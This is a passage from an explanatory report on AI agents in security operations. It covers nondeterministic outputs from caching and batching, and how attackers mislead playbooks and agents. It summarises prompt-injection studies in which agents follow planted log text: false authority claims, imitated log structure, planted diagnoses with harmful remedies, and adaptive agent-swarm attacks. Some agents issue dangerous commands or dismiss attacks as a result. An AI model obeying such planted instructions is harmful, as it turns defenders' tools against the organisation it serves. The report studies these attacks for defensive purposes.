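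LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) includes a test of this on SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models. In its normal mode, 50 trials with one type of prompt produced up to 18 different outputs. In a mode that fixes the order of addition, every type of prompt produced only one distinct output.

A tiny numerical difference usually changes nothing, but once it has changed a token, the rest of the output tends to differ too. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time, then again at six per second so that the server batched them. Each output was 512 tokens long. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched, and some outputs matched throughout. After the first mismatch, most outputs had almost no further stretch of matching tokens, because each new token becomes part of the input for the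 next one and the two runs therefore had different inputs from that point on.

### How a cache can change a tool call

Caching has a similar effect, and agents depend on it heavily because the model must process the whole transcript at every step. Servers usually keep the intermediate results for the part already processed and compute only the rest. This prefix caching changes the shape of the calculation, and probably the order in which numbers are added.

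*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates the effect of the cache. The experiment ran 80 exercises, in which a model calls tools over several steps, on ten combinations of model, number format and serving program. The temperature was zero, the seed was fixed, and the server handled one request at a time, so neither sampling nor batching could vary. In all ten combinations, two runs with the cache off matched exactly, including the probability of every token. When the cache was on, between 36.2% and 91.2% of the exercises differed from the uncached run in at least one token or in the number of requests.

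Repeated cached runs could also differ from each other, because the cache held material from earlier requests. One serving program, llama.cpp, has a second cache that stores whole conversations and is on by default. With one model, 31 of the 80 exercises gave a different result when repeated with this second cache on, and only 1 did with it off. When the researchers restored the prefix cache to the same state before each run, the cached runs repeated exactly, so the server behaved deterministically for a given cache state.

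The experiment also recorded how close the top two tokens were wherever the cached and uncached runs could be compared. The figures below are for a seven-billion-parameter model with weights compressed to about four bits each.

| Gap between the top two scores | Positions | Positions where the token changed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.01 to 0.03 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.03 to 0.1 | 33 | 14 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 90 | 22 |
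| 0.3 to 1 | 246 | 20 |
| 1 to 3 | 629 | 4 |
| Above 3 | 8,038 | 0 |

Near-ties between the top two tokens were rare, but a long transcript contains many tokens, and a change in just one can lead to a different response. In this model, the cache typically changed the gap between the top two scores by 0.16, which is enough to reverse the gap of 0.02 in the Toronto example.

Suppose the agent handles the same sign-in twice at temperature zero, with the same instructions and settings. Without the cache, "disable account" scores 14.02 and "read tickets" scores 14.00, so the agent disables the account. With the cache, the scores are 13.96 and 14.03, so the agent reads the tickets, finds the note about the mobile provider and closes the alert.

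The same model diverged on an average of 37.4% of exercises with uncompressed 16-bit weights, compared with 82.5% for the four-bit version. Another test suggested that most of this difference came from how llama.cpp computes with compressed weights. The exact rates may therefore not apply to other serving programs or to the much larger models behind commercial services.

Output that varies between runs is not necessarily worse. On 500 school arithmetic problems, the four-bit model worded 45.4% of its answers differently in the cached and uncached runs, but only 12 answers changed between right and wrong. The cached run was right in nine of those cases and the uncached run in three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models solved too few of the tool-use exercises to show whether the same holds for agents.

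### The cost of exact repetition

Engineers can remove the effect of batching by making the processor add numbers in the same order for every batch size, but this gives up some of the shortcuts that make a busy server fast. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34.35% with its deterministic mode, compared with 61.5% for the earlier version from Thinking Machines, and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results. Gond and colleagues found that the LMSYS mode cut throughput by 24% to 36% when the server worked through a large backlog. Zhao and colleagues, who used much larger models, measured losses of up to 74%.

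A server that loses 36% of its throughput needs about 1.6 times as many machine-hours for the same work, and one that loses 74% needs nearly four times as many. A request that requires deterministic output can also slow down the other requests in its batch. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server processing 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and the rate fell to about 415.

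Both groups propose faster methods. In Gond and colleagues' design, the server generates tokens at normal speed and then recomputes them in blocks of a fixed size. If a token doesn't match, the server discards everything after it and continues from the corrected token. Only requests that need exact repetition go through this check. In the test with 11 requests, the server generated 911 tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues process each new prompt separately and then pad every batch to the same size with dummy entries. One step of token generation took 19.4 milliseconds on the standard system, 88.4 with the fixed order of addition and 32.6 with their method.

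*Same Request, Different Answer* found that turning off the prefix cache also made runs repeatable, as long as nothing else varied. But it cites an evaluation in which caching cut the cost of long agent sessions by 41% to 80%, and a SOC that turned the cache off would lose most of that saving.

A SOC that buys access to a model over the internet usually can't make any of these changes, since the provider controls the server. A SOC that runs its own server could make them, but an upgrade could still alter the output. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes in hardware, software or number format from their guarantee.

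A deterministic server also guarantees the same output only for identical input. This helps an engineer reproduce a fault, but the next alert of this type will have a different time, address and account name, and any of these can shift the scores. The agent could still disable one employee's account and read the tickets for the next employee instead. The playbook treats both employees alike because it tests only three facts.

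### When the evidence or the model changes

A live investigation rarely has the same input twice. If the agent searches "the past hour" at 09:52 and again at 10:20, it gets different records. Some logs arrive late, and the help desk may add a comment between the two runs. The agent's stored notes from earlier incidents may also have grown. If the ticket system takes too long to reply, the program running the agent may retry the request in one run and continue without the tickets in another.

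Reference material changes as well. *The Road of Adaptive AI for Precision in Cybersecurity* (Garg, 2025), which draws on experience of building language-model systems for security work, describes knowledge about vulnerabilities and exploits as constantly changing. Systems therefore have to keep retrieving new text or retraining their models. Retrieval can also bring in irrelevant passages that make the answer worse. An agent that looks up the Toronto address in a threat database might thus reach a different conclusion after an update, whether or not the update justifies it.

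Hydari and Iqbal recommend freezing or recording the model's input and the tools' outputs when someone needs to repeat a run. That works in a test, but during an incident the SOC wants the newest logs and has to accept that they may change the response.

The system itself can also change when a provider replaces a model with a newer version or an engineer rewrites a sentence in the instructions. The effect can be large. When Tsegai and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with a small Llama model, the F1 score of the AIDA triage design fell close to zero. A reviewer can work out which rows of the table change when someone edits one condition of the Toronto playbook, but a new model could change the response to any alert.

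### Nineteen office tasks, ten runs each

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much agents' actions vary when they repeat a task. Six models each attempted the same 19 tasks ten times, which produced 1,140 traces. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.3 70B and four OpenAI models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families.

The tasks came from office work, such as finding a contact, booking a meeting or adding up the value of stock. Four were deliberately vague, such as "What should I focus on this week?" The ten simulated tools always returned the same result for the same call, so any variation had to come from the models and their servers. The temperature was 1.0 throughout, so the study shows how agents vary under common default settings but can't separate random sampling from numerical causes.

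One measure, tool-sequence similarity, compares the names of the tools and their order:

TSS = average over all pairs of runs of [1 − d(s, s′) / max(|s|, |s′|)]

Here s and s′ are the sequences of tool names in two runs, |s| is the number of calls in s, and d is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. Ten runs make 45 pairs. Suppose the agent searches the sign-ins, reads the tickets and closes the Toronto alert in one run, but searches the sign-ins and disables the account in another. The two sequences are two edits apart. The longer one has three calls, so the similarity is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

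The second measure, argument consistency, compares the values that the agent passes to the tools:

AC = average over all pairs of runs and shared steps of |f ∩ f′| / |f ∪ f′|

For each step that both runs reach, f and f′ are the sets of argument-value pairs in the two calls. The formula divides the number of pairs the calls share by the number of distinct pairs across both.

Average tool-sequence similarity was 0.87, and average argument consistency was 0.69. The agents usually chose similar tools in a similar order but varied more in the arguments they gave them. Part of the gap comes from how argument consistency is defined. It normally drops to zero at any step where the tools differ, and "Alice" and "alice" count as different values. The final written answers matched word for word in fewer than 5% of comparisons.

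Llama 3.3 70B had a tool-sequence similarity of 0.71, while the other five models scored between 0.87 and 0.92. Task vagueness affected argument consistency more than the choice of model did. Argument consistency was 0.52 on vague tasks and 0.72 on the rest, while tool-sequence similarity was 0.79 on vague tasks and 0.89 on the rest. The Toronto agent's instruction to disable the account "if the evidence points to a compromise" is also vague because it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because each category had only three or four tasks.

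When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. Yagubyan suggests comparing an agent's first two calls with a reference run and sending any deviation to a person. However, even the hardest tasks took only three calls on average, so most of the opportunities to diverge came early. An investigation of a stolen account could take many more calls, and the one that cuts off a user's access is likely to come at the end.

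### Why a harmless variation may not stay harmless

Yagubyan also scored every run for correctness, and 77.1% passed. Runs were correct 90.2% of the time for combinations of model and task with a tool-sequence similarity of at least 0.90, compared with 61.2% for the others. Argument consistency was not detectably related to correctness. Yagubyan concludes that variation in the arguments was harmless because the differences were mostly in search words, date formats and the phrasing of messages.

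In incident response, one of the arguments names the account or the computer to cut off. Consider three possible runs on the Toronto alert, in which the employee's account is "pshaw" and a colleague's is "pshah":

| Run | First call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| A | Search sign-ins: pshaw, 7 days | Disable: pshaw, reason "suspected theft" |
| B | Search sign-ins: pshaw, 14 days | Disable: pshaw, reason "suspected theft" |
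| C | Search sign-ins: pshaw, 7 days | Disable: pshah, reason "suspected theft" |

All three runs use the same tools in the same order, so their tool-sequence similarity is 1. Runs A and B differ only in how far back they search. Their argument consistency is 1/3 for the first call and 1 for the second, an average of 0.67. Runs A and C have the same average, with 1 for the first call and 1/3 for the second, even though run C locked out the wrong person and left the intruder's access in place.

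An office agent can make the same kind of mistake by emailing the wrong person. The correctness check did test some important arguments, such as the recipient's address, but argument consistency averages these with all the trivial ones. A SOC could instead check each action's target separately and require an exact match. The study doesn't show how often agents would fail that check, because none of its tools could disable an account or isolate a computer.

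### Identical scores or identical actions

*Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (Drammeh, 2025) appears to have solved the problem of inconsistent responses, reporting "zero quality variance" over 116 runs. The incident was an outage rather than an attack. A login service had started to fail after an update to version 2.4.0, and the right response was to return to version 2.3.0 and check the database connections.

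Drammeh compared one call to a model with a chain of three calls, in which the first diagnosed the fault, the second proposed actions and the third assessed their risks. Both used TinyLlama, a very small model with about one billion parameters, at a temperature of 0.7. A program then scored each set of recommendations:

DQ = 0.4·V + 0.3·S + 0.3·R

V is the share of actions that are technically possible. S measures how specific the actions are, with full marks for any that contain a version number or an exact command. R measures correctness by counting how many words of the reference solution appear in the action. The chain scored 0.692 in every run, while the single call averaged 0.403 with a small spread.

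The "zero" is the spread of this score, and different actions can have the same score. The reference solution, "rollback auth-service deployment to v2.3.0 verify database connection pool", has nine words. The action "rollback auth-service to v2.3.0" contains four of them, or 44%, and "rollback auth-service to v2.4.0" contains three, or 33%. Drammeh's rules give 0.50 for correctness to any overlap from 30% to 49%. Both actions therefore get 0.50 for correctness and full marks for being specific, although the second would leave the service on the faulty version.

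The 116 runs may still have produced identical actions, but the results include only scores, timings and the number of actions, not how many different commands the chain recommended. Even if the actions were identical, a constant score would be weak evidence because every run used the same incident. The score was also not very good, as the chain's actions averaged only 0.417 out of 1 for correctness.

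The software company Augment Code overstates the claim in a guide to agents for incident management. It writes that multi-agent systems reduced "recommendation variance" in a published study, then cites the zero-variance result over 116 trials. A buyer could easily take this to mean that the system recommended the same action every time.

### Two departures in 200 alerts

Even a small rate of variation matters over many alerts. If an agent takes the intended action on 99% of alerts, and each alert is independent of the others, the expected number of departures over 200 alerts is 200 × 0.01 = 2. The chance of no departures is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, and the chance of three or more is about 32%. A departure could be as minor as an unnecessary ticket or as serious as disabling an account and stopping the payroll.

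Real alerts are unlikely to be independent in this way. The agent may handle clear cases identically every time and vary only on close ones. Suppose 196 of the 200 alerts are clear and each of the other four has a 50% chance of a departure. The average is still two departures, but the chance of none falls to 1 in 16, or about 6%. Testing this agent on a few clear alerts would not reveal the variation.

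Running the agent three times and taking the majority decision reduces rare, independent errors. If each run departs from the intended action 1% of the time, the majority does so only about 0.03% of the time. Voting doesn't make the result more predictable when the agent is equally likely to choose either of two actions, and it can't correct a mistake that most runs share. In Tsegai and colleagues' triage test, a majority vote over three investigations missed slightly more attacks than a single investigation did.

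### Playbooks and people vary too

A playbook repeats its response only if the systems it consults give the same replies. If the lookup of VPN addresses times out, the Toronto playbook may stop, try again or treat the missing answer as a no, depending on how its author set it up. If it treats the missing answer as a no, a slow server could cause an employee on the company VPN to lose access to his account. A new entry in the staff directory can also move an account from one row of the table to another. The changing data and timeouts that Hydari and Iqbal list for agents therefore affect playbooks too. With a playbook, though, an engineer who knows the three replies can tell which branch it will take.

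Human analysts can also respond differently to the same alert. Bridges and colleagues describe junior analysts' checks as only roughly scripted, and an analyst with a long queue may well skip the search through the tickets. It is harder to say whether people vary more than agents, because Yagubyan's study had no human participants and Drammeh's experiment only simulated its "manual" condition. The simulation drew response times around an assumed average of 120 seconds and produced no recommendations. A fair comparison would give the same analysts the same alerts twice, some weeks apart, and count how often they took the same action against the same account.

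Repeatability is also dangerous when the rule is wrong. Suppose the renamed log value still prevents the playbook from recognizing hardware keys, and the company gives 200 ordinary employees with such keys the mobile connection that routes traffic through Canada. Each of them triggers an alert. The playbook should open 200 tickets, but it disables all 200 accounts. An agent that takes the intended action 99% of the time would disable about two. The playbook's mistake would be obvious within the hour, and correcting one condition would keep it from recurring. The agent's mistakes would do far less damage, but the SOC might take much longer to notice them and would have no single condition to correct.

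## How attackers mislead playbooks and agents

The Toronto playbook goes wrong when a log value is renamed. An attacker who knows or guesses a playbook's conditions can also cause errors deliberately, either by keeping the playbook from acting or by getting it to act against somebody else.

### Forged addresses and automatic blocking

The easiest way for an attacker to get past a playbook is to avoid triggering it. Fail2ban, an open-source program that protects servers against password guessing, works much like a playbook with one branch. As GitHub Security Lab explains, it scans the system log for failed logins and blocks an address after several failures. An attacker who makes only a few guesses from each of many addresses stays below the limit on all of them. The rule behind the Toronto alert has a similar gap. An intruder who connects through a server in Leeds never appears to travel,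 so neither a playbook nor an agent that waits for that alert would start.

Getting a playbook to act against the wrong party takes more skill. Fail2ban identifies the address to block from a line of text, part of which comes from whoever is trying to log in. Tenable's *CVE-2006-6302* describes a flaw in versions up to 0.7.4 that let an attacker get an address blocked by including it in the login name. Daniel Cid's *Log injection* (2007) describes further attacks of this kind on fail2ban and two similar tools, BlockHosts and DenyHosts. In the worst case, described in Cid's *Remote log injection paper*, the attacker inserted a wildcard that matches every address, and the tool blocked the whole internet, including addresses its owner had listed as always allowed.

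An attacker can also forge the traffic itself, because the sender of an internet packet fills in its source address and can often use someone else's. In October 2024, somebody sent large numbers of connection requests that appeared to come from relays of Tor, a volunteer-run network that hides where its users' traffic comes from. According to Osservatorio Nessuno's *censorship attack against the tor network* (2024), the sender targeted honeypots (decoy computers that attract intruders) and networks whose detection systems send complaints about suspicious traffic, sometimes automatically. The complaints went to the data centers that host the relays, according to the Tor Project's *Defending the Tor network*.

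*Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22* (gus, 2024), a message to relay operators, reports that only a few relays went offline temporarily. According to SecurityWeek, one service behind many of the complaints began working on a way to recognize forged addresses after a relay operator urged people to ignore the service's reports.

The automatic response in this case was a complaint, and it hurt outsiders. A playbook that blocks an address because of connection requests alone can be tricked in the same way, and its owner would suffer if the forged address belonged to a customer or supplier. The trick is much harder if the playbook waits for a failed login before blocking. The reply to a forged request goes to the real owner of the address, so the attacker normally can't complete the connection to attempt a login.

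In all these attacks, the attacker chose the target of an action that the program's author had already chosen. The worst branch of the Toronto playbook disables one ordinary account. Someone with a stolen password could trigger that branch and lock the employee out by signing in from another continent. They couldn't get the playbook to disable an administrator, because it waits for a person before taking that step, or to delete a log, because no row contains that action. But as the wildcard attack shows, a single permitted action can do a lot of damage when nothing limits its target.

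### Evidence that the attacker writes

An agent that starts from the same alerts inherits these problems. It also reads far more text than a playbook does, and outsiders write much of it. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, divide the fields of a cloud log into those that the provider derives itself and those that the client supplies. The client chooses the names of the files it requests, for example, and the provider records them word for word. The evidence on the Toronto sign-in divides in much the same way:

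| Evidence | Who determines what it contains |
|---|---|
| Time and result of the sign-in | The sign-in system |
| Source address | The network, although the intruder chooses where to connect from |
| Description of the browser | The intruder's software, which can send any text |
| User name in a failed sign-in | Whoever types it |
| Subject lines in the mailbox log | Anyone who sends the employee an email |
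| Help-desk tickets | Employees, or anyone using their accounts |

A message in the browser description does not affect the playbook's three checks. But an agent reads the message in the same context as its instructions, and the model relies only on its training to determine which text to follow. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in data that a language model reads and then treats as an instruction or trusted guidance.

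Attackers can place the text with almost no effort. A SOC records attacks deliberately, so one request to a server can carry both the intrusion attempt and a message to whatever reads the log. By contrast, an attacker targeting someone who uses a model to read web pages must first get that person to open the right page. Manivannan and Alharthi note that decoys make the problem worse, because a decoy that accepts files lets an attacker write anything for a defender to read. They specify a way to separate the client's text from the rest before it reaches the model, but their prototype does not include it.

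Planted text can mislead an agent without looking like a command. Suppose the intruder had already got into the employee's mailbox the day before the Toronto sign-in, and wrote to the help desk in his name with the same story about the mobile provider. The ticket would have exactly the same wording as the one that led the agent to the right answer earlier, but this time the agent would reach the wrong one. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions would miss the ticket because it contains none.

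Some attackers want the agent to do nothing, and others want it to do something harmful. The intruder needs only a wrong verdict to keep the Toronto alert closed, so even an agent that can only search and read is worth attacking. An attacker who wants an administrator's account disabled needs an agent with response authority, or a person who follows the agent's advice. The experiments below cover both aims.

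### Getting an attack overlooked

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how often planted text makes a model overlook an attack. For each condition they used 200 synthetic log entries, of which 120 recorded attacks such as command injection or attempts to log in with stolen passwords. They added a message to every malicious entry, in one field that an outside attacker could write to. GPT-4o-mini then had to label the entry, summarize it or recommend a response.

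They tried four kinds of message:

- a direct order to disregard earlier instructions
- a false claim of authority, such as a note that seems to come from the security team
- an imitation of the log's structure, so that the entry appears to end and a verdict appears to follow
- an instruction that looks like encoded data

They combined these with four levels of defense. The first was no defense. The second put tags around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The third added a filter that removed suspicious words. The fourth used the tags without the filter and restricted the model's answers to a fixed set, such as three permitted labels. Four kinds of message, four defenses and three tasks make 48 conditions.

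Direct orders succeeded in at most 15% of cases in any condition, and the instructions that looked encoded never succeeded. On the labeling task, neither caused a single malicious entry to pass as harmless. This result also works as a control, because it means that the model could recognize these attacks when the message had no pull on it. The other two kinds of message were far more effective:

| Task | False authority, no defense | False authority, fixed answers | Imitated structure, no defense | Imitated structure, fixed answers |
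|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label the entry | 68% | 33% | 17% | 16% |
| Summarize it | 49% | 24% | 96% | 38% |
| Recommend a response | 34% | 20% | 39% | 10% |

Averaged over all the messages and tasks, the attack success rate fell from 26.6% with no defense to 11.8% with fixed answers, the strongest defense overall. The 11.8% figure understates the risk to a SOC because it includes two kinds of message that hardly ever worked, which an attacker would soon stop using. For the other two kinds, false authority and imitated structure, the average fell from 50.5% with no defense to 23.5% with fixed answers.

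The defense that worked best on average sometimes did worse than a simpler one. When the model had to label entries, false claims of authority succeeded 15% of the time with only the tags and the warning, but 33% of the time when the program also limited the answers. Limiting the answers keeps the attacker's wording out of the output, but the model still reads the message, which can affect the answer it chooses.

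The summaries are the most worrying result for a SOC that relies on people to check the model's work. With no defense, the imitated structure led the model in 96% of cases to leave the attack out of the summary, play it down or conclude that nobody needed to act. The model never wrote outright that an entry was benign, but an analyst who read only the summary would see no reason to object.

GPT-4o-mini was already an old, small model when the study appeared, and it had no tools. An agent with tools could have checked whether the colleague in the note exists, although it might have read more planted text while checking. Pandey and Bhujang call the results a snapshot of one model.

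They recommend requiring a model to cite specific fields for any harmless verdict and to recommend inaction only on explicit evidence that a program can check. The second requirement matters more because the AIDA triage design may dismiss an alert on positive evidence of a harmless explanation, and a planted explanation also looks like positive evidence. For the Toronto alert, a program could look for the employee's mobile provider in a register of approved changes that ordinary accounts can't edit. The intruder's email to the help desk would then not count as evidence on its own.

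### Getting a harmful command executed

In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) gave each agent a problem to investigate in a cloud system, with three tools for reading data and two for running commands. The test program intercepted every command before it could run. Shah planted 32 attacks in logs, error reports and similar records. Some were meant to make the agent give an account more rights or copy data out, and six were meant to make it download and run a program or open a connection for the attacker. Another ten records contained realistic errors but no attack.

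Eight models each processed every record five times, for 160 trials with attacks and 50 without per model. The first column of the table gives the share of attack trials in which the first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word. The second counts trials with any dangerous command. The third repeats the first measure with an added instruction to report findings and not execute fixes. The last gives the share of harmless records on which the agent, without that instruction, issued a dangerous command.

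| Model | Planted command | Any dangerous command | Planted command, told not to execute | Dangerous command on harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
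| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

The most effective attacks looked like ordinary repair instructions. GPT-4o resisted an obvious attack in all five trials but fell for one that cited an invented company procedure in all five. Devstral justified one planted command on the grounds that the logs documented the resolution. Gemini removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and then issued the rest of it, which would have changed a setting on a live system.

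The last column helps interpret the second. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands slightly more often on harmless records than on attacked ones, so its 15.6% may reflect a general readiness to make repairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued none on harmless records and 31 in the 160 attack trials, so the planted text seems to have affected its behavior even though it never copied the planted command. It flagged the planted text in 115 of the 160 trials, so recognizing an attack didn't always keep it from issuing dangerous commands.

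Telling the models not to execute anything worked for all of them except Llama, and with that instruction none of them issued dangerous commands on the harmless records. But the instruction also removes the reason for giving an agent authority to respond to incidents. A SOC that only wants an investigation could get more protection by not giving the agent tools that run commands, because Llama still issued the planted command in 30% of trials despite the instruction.

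Commercial filters gave almost no protection. Microsoft's filter flagged 1 of the 32 attacks, Google's flagged none, and an open-source classifier flagged 1 attack and 1 harmless record. Amazon's did not inspect the results of tool calls. Yet the filters caught the same attacks when Shah submitted them without the surrounding timestamps, service names and error messages. Shah reported the problem to Google, which replied that its reward program did not cover bypasses of its safety guardrails.

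LogJack probably overstates the danger for a well-designed response agent, because the tools in its test accepted any command. An attacker's message could not make the Toronto agent install software, because the agent has no tool for that, but it could name an account for the agent to disable. Shah also wrote the attacks by hand, and the test used simple text patterns to classify commands as dangerous.

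### A false diagnosis with a harmful remedy

Attackers can also plant an explanation and leave the agent to draw the conclusion. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, a paper for the USENIX Security symposium, did this to agents that diagnose faults in computer systems and recommend or carry out a remedy. Such agents work much like a SOC agent. The attack needs no password and no knowledge of the agent:

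1. A program explores the public part of a website and lists every place that accepts input.
2. It sends faulty requests to those places, so that the site records errors that include the attacker's text. The text gives a plausible but false cause for the errors and a remedy that would weaken the system.
3. The flood of errors sets off an alert, which starts the agent. In the experiments, this took more than 100 errors in a minute.
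4. The agent looks for the cause, finds the planted explanation and adopts the remedy.

The only faults in the websites were the errors that the attack produced. The attacker's three remedies were to install software from the attacker's source, go back to a version with a known weakness, or weaken a security setting. The researchers tried all 36 combinations of three websites, two agent designs, two models and three remedies, five times each. The agent's remedy matched the attacker's in 90% of the 180 trials. The rate was 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with the newer GPT-4.1. Another model judged the matches, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 they checked by hand.

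When they replaced the false diagnosis with ten standard injection phrases found online, the attack never succeeded. In more than half of those trials, the agent recognized the text as malicious and proposed countermeasures. Testing an agent only with well-known phrases could therefore lead a SOC to think the agent is safer than it is. Of the three detectors the researchers tried, those from Microsoft and Meta missed every false diagnosis, and the third missed 85%.

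The agents also made the false diagnosis more convincing by looking up details the attacker had never known or mentioned, such as the exact version of the web server, and adding them to their explanations. A person at an approval gate would then see a proposal that fits the company's own systems. The approver would do better to ask where the proposed remedy came from, since its only source might be an error message containing a visitor's text.

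Pasquini and colleagues expect the attack to work on SOC agents too, because those agents read the same kinds of data, but they didn't test any. The failure of the standard phrases is probably the result that depends most on the setting. A SOC agent ought to be more suspicious of its logs than a repair agent, but a SOC's logs contain so many real attacks that hostile text doesn't stand out.

### Hiding what outsiders wrote

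Pasquini and colleagues also built AIOpsShield, a defense that does not depend on recognizing an attack. Before the agent goes into service, a program sends a unique marker through every input it can find and checks where the marker appears in the logs. This shows which fields outsiders can write to. The program then prepares a template for each type of log entry. When the agent requests logs, ordinary code replaces the text in those fields with neutral labels, such as "User#12".

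The same text always gets the same label, so an agent can still see that one visitor caused 50 errors even though it can't read what the visitor wrote. None of the earlier attacks worked with the defense in place. The researchers also ran 12 repair tasks three times each, without any attack. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the defense and in 17 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

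This works because a visitor's text rarely helps to explain why a server is failing. In a SOC, however, that text may be the evidence. An agent can't decide whether a web request was an attempt to break into a database if it sees only a placeholder such as "Request#7".

Masking would be useful for only some fields in the Toronto case. Replacing the browser description with "Browser#42" would remove any message an attacker had put there, and the agent could still check whether the employee had used the same browser before. Replacing the help-desk note with "Comment#7" would remove the explanation that gave the agent an advantage over the playbook. A SOC could mask just the fields that the agent only needs to compare with earlier values, but an attacker could still use any field left readable.

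The defense also depends on finding every input. Pasquini and colleagues argue that this favors the defender, who can read the source code and try every form, while the attacker sees only the public side. They concede that some log entries may have no regular structure for a template to match. A SOC collects logs from many products whose source code it has never seen, so it would have more trouble listing every input than the owner of one website would.

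### Attackers who try again

In all the experiments above, the attacks stayed the same whatever the agent did. A real attacker can see that one wording has failed and try another. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) shows how much this matters for two prompt-based defenses. One uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, much like the tags in Pandey and Bhujang's test. The other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on it. Fixed attacks from a standard set had success rates as low as 1%. A program that searched for better wordings in response to each defense succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Human testers also beat the two defenses 265 and 178 times.

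Models have become harder to mislead since then. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report that fewer than 1% of attacks from a public competition among human testers succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The team wanted to know whether this meant the problem was nearly solved.

The test used 100 scenarios in which a model uses tools to carry out a user's request and the last tool result contains the attacker's text. An attempt succeeds if the model then makes a particular call unrelated to the request, with the right tool and nearly exact arguments. For each scenario, sixteen copies of an attacking model, working in teams of two, made up to 320 attempts in total. They tried different wordings, shared notes and studied the best attempts so far. The table gives the share of scenarios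 in which every attempt failed.

| Model under attack | Weakest Gemini attacker, 150 attempts | Strongest attacker, 150 attempts | Strongest attacker, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 1% | 1% |

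The strongest attacker was Gemini 4 Argon itself, Google's newest model at the time. It was better than the others at making the unwanted call look like a necessary step in the user's task. The three models at the bottom of the table have openly available weights, so they matter especially to organizations that want to run an agent on their own servers. A SOC's choice of model makes a large difference, but even the best model failed in about a third of the scenarios when a strong attacker had enough attempts.

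Successful attacks also helped with later ones. In one comparison, the strongest attacker had 150 attempts per scenario against Gemini 3.8 Flash. The model resisted in 35% of the scenarios when the attacker started with no stored strategies and could not save any, but in only 5% when the attacker could save what had worked and reuse it in later scenarios. An attacker who targets many companies that use the same SOC product could learn in the same way.

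These figures don't directly measure the risk to a SOC. The unwanted calls were mostly harmless, so a model that made them might still refuse to disable every administrator's account. The team also tested the Gemini models without the defenses that Google runs outside the model. In a smaller test with those defenses on, a different attacker beat Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios with up to 25 attempts. That test also used different scenarios and fewer attempts, so it can't isolate the effect of the outer defenses.

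The swarm also learned the result of every attempt. The intruder in the Toronto case can't read the agent's output, and hundreds of odd messages in the logs might attract attention. But an account that keeps working would suggest to the intruder that the agent closed the alert. They could also practice beforehand on their own copy of the agent if they knew which product the SOC used.

### Whether a fix closes the hole

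Fixing a playbook doesn't always work the first time either. The developers of fail2ban fixed the flaw that let an attacker put an address in the login name, but Cid then got the same result through a different log message. According to Tenable's *CVE-2007-4321*, that attack placed the address in the text a connecting program sends to identify its protocol version. The developers released another fix. Replying to Cid on Full Disclosure, a security mailing list, another researcher recalled warning the tools' developers a year earlier that there were "undoubtedly more attacks", and called the design fundamentally flawed.

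But each correction to fail2ban could be final for the case it covered. An engineer can replay the forged log line, confirm that the program now ignores it, and rely on that result until somebody changes the code. An outsider's text can also enter the log line in only a limited number of places. If the login service stored the address in a separate field that outsiders could not write to, fail2ban would no longer need to search a sentence for it, and this class of attack would disappear.

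An engineer who adds a warning about a particular trick to an agent's instructions can't test it against every wording of that trick. Training makes a model more resistant, as the difference between Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon suggests, but the newer model's score still fell from 100% against the weaker attackers to 87% when the attacker improved. A SOC that tested its agent last year would therefore have to test it again with this year's attackers, even if nobody had changed the agent.

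Fixes in the code around the model can be as reliable as fixes in a playbook. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes an earlier study of a check on where an agent's information came from. The check relied on claims about origin in the text itself, so one planted line defeated it in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The attack failed when the program instead linked each tool result to the call that produced it. AIOpsShield similarly removes an attacker's message from a masked field, however it is worded.

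Code can also limit what an attacker gains from a successful message. The Toronto agent's tool accepts any account, so one planted sentence could do much more harm than the playbook could. If the tool accepted only the account in the alert and required approval for administrators, the attacker could at most lock out one employee, as with the playbook. The intruder who used the employee's password would still have a reason to plant a message, because they want the agent to close the alert, which it can do without a dangerous tool.

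## Policy written in the prompt and policy enforced by code

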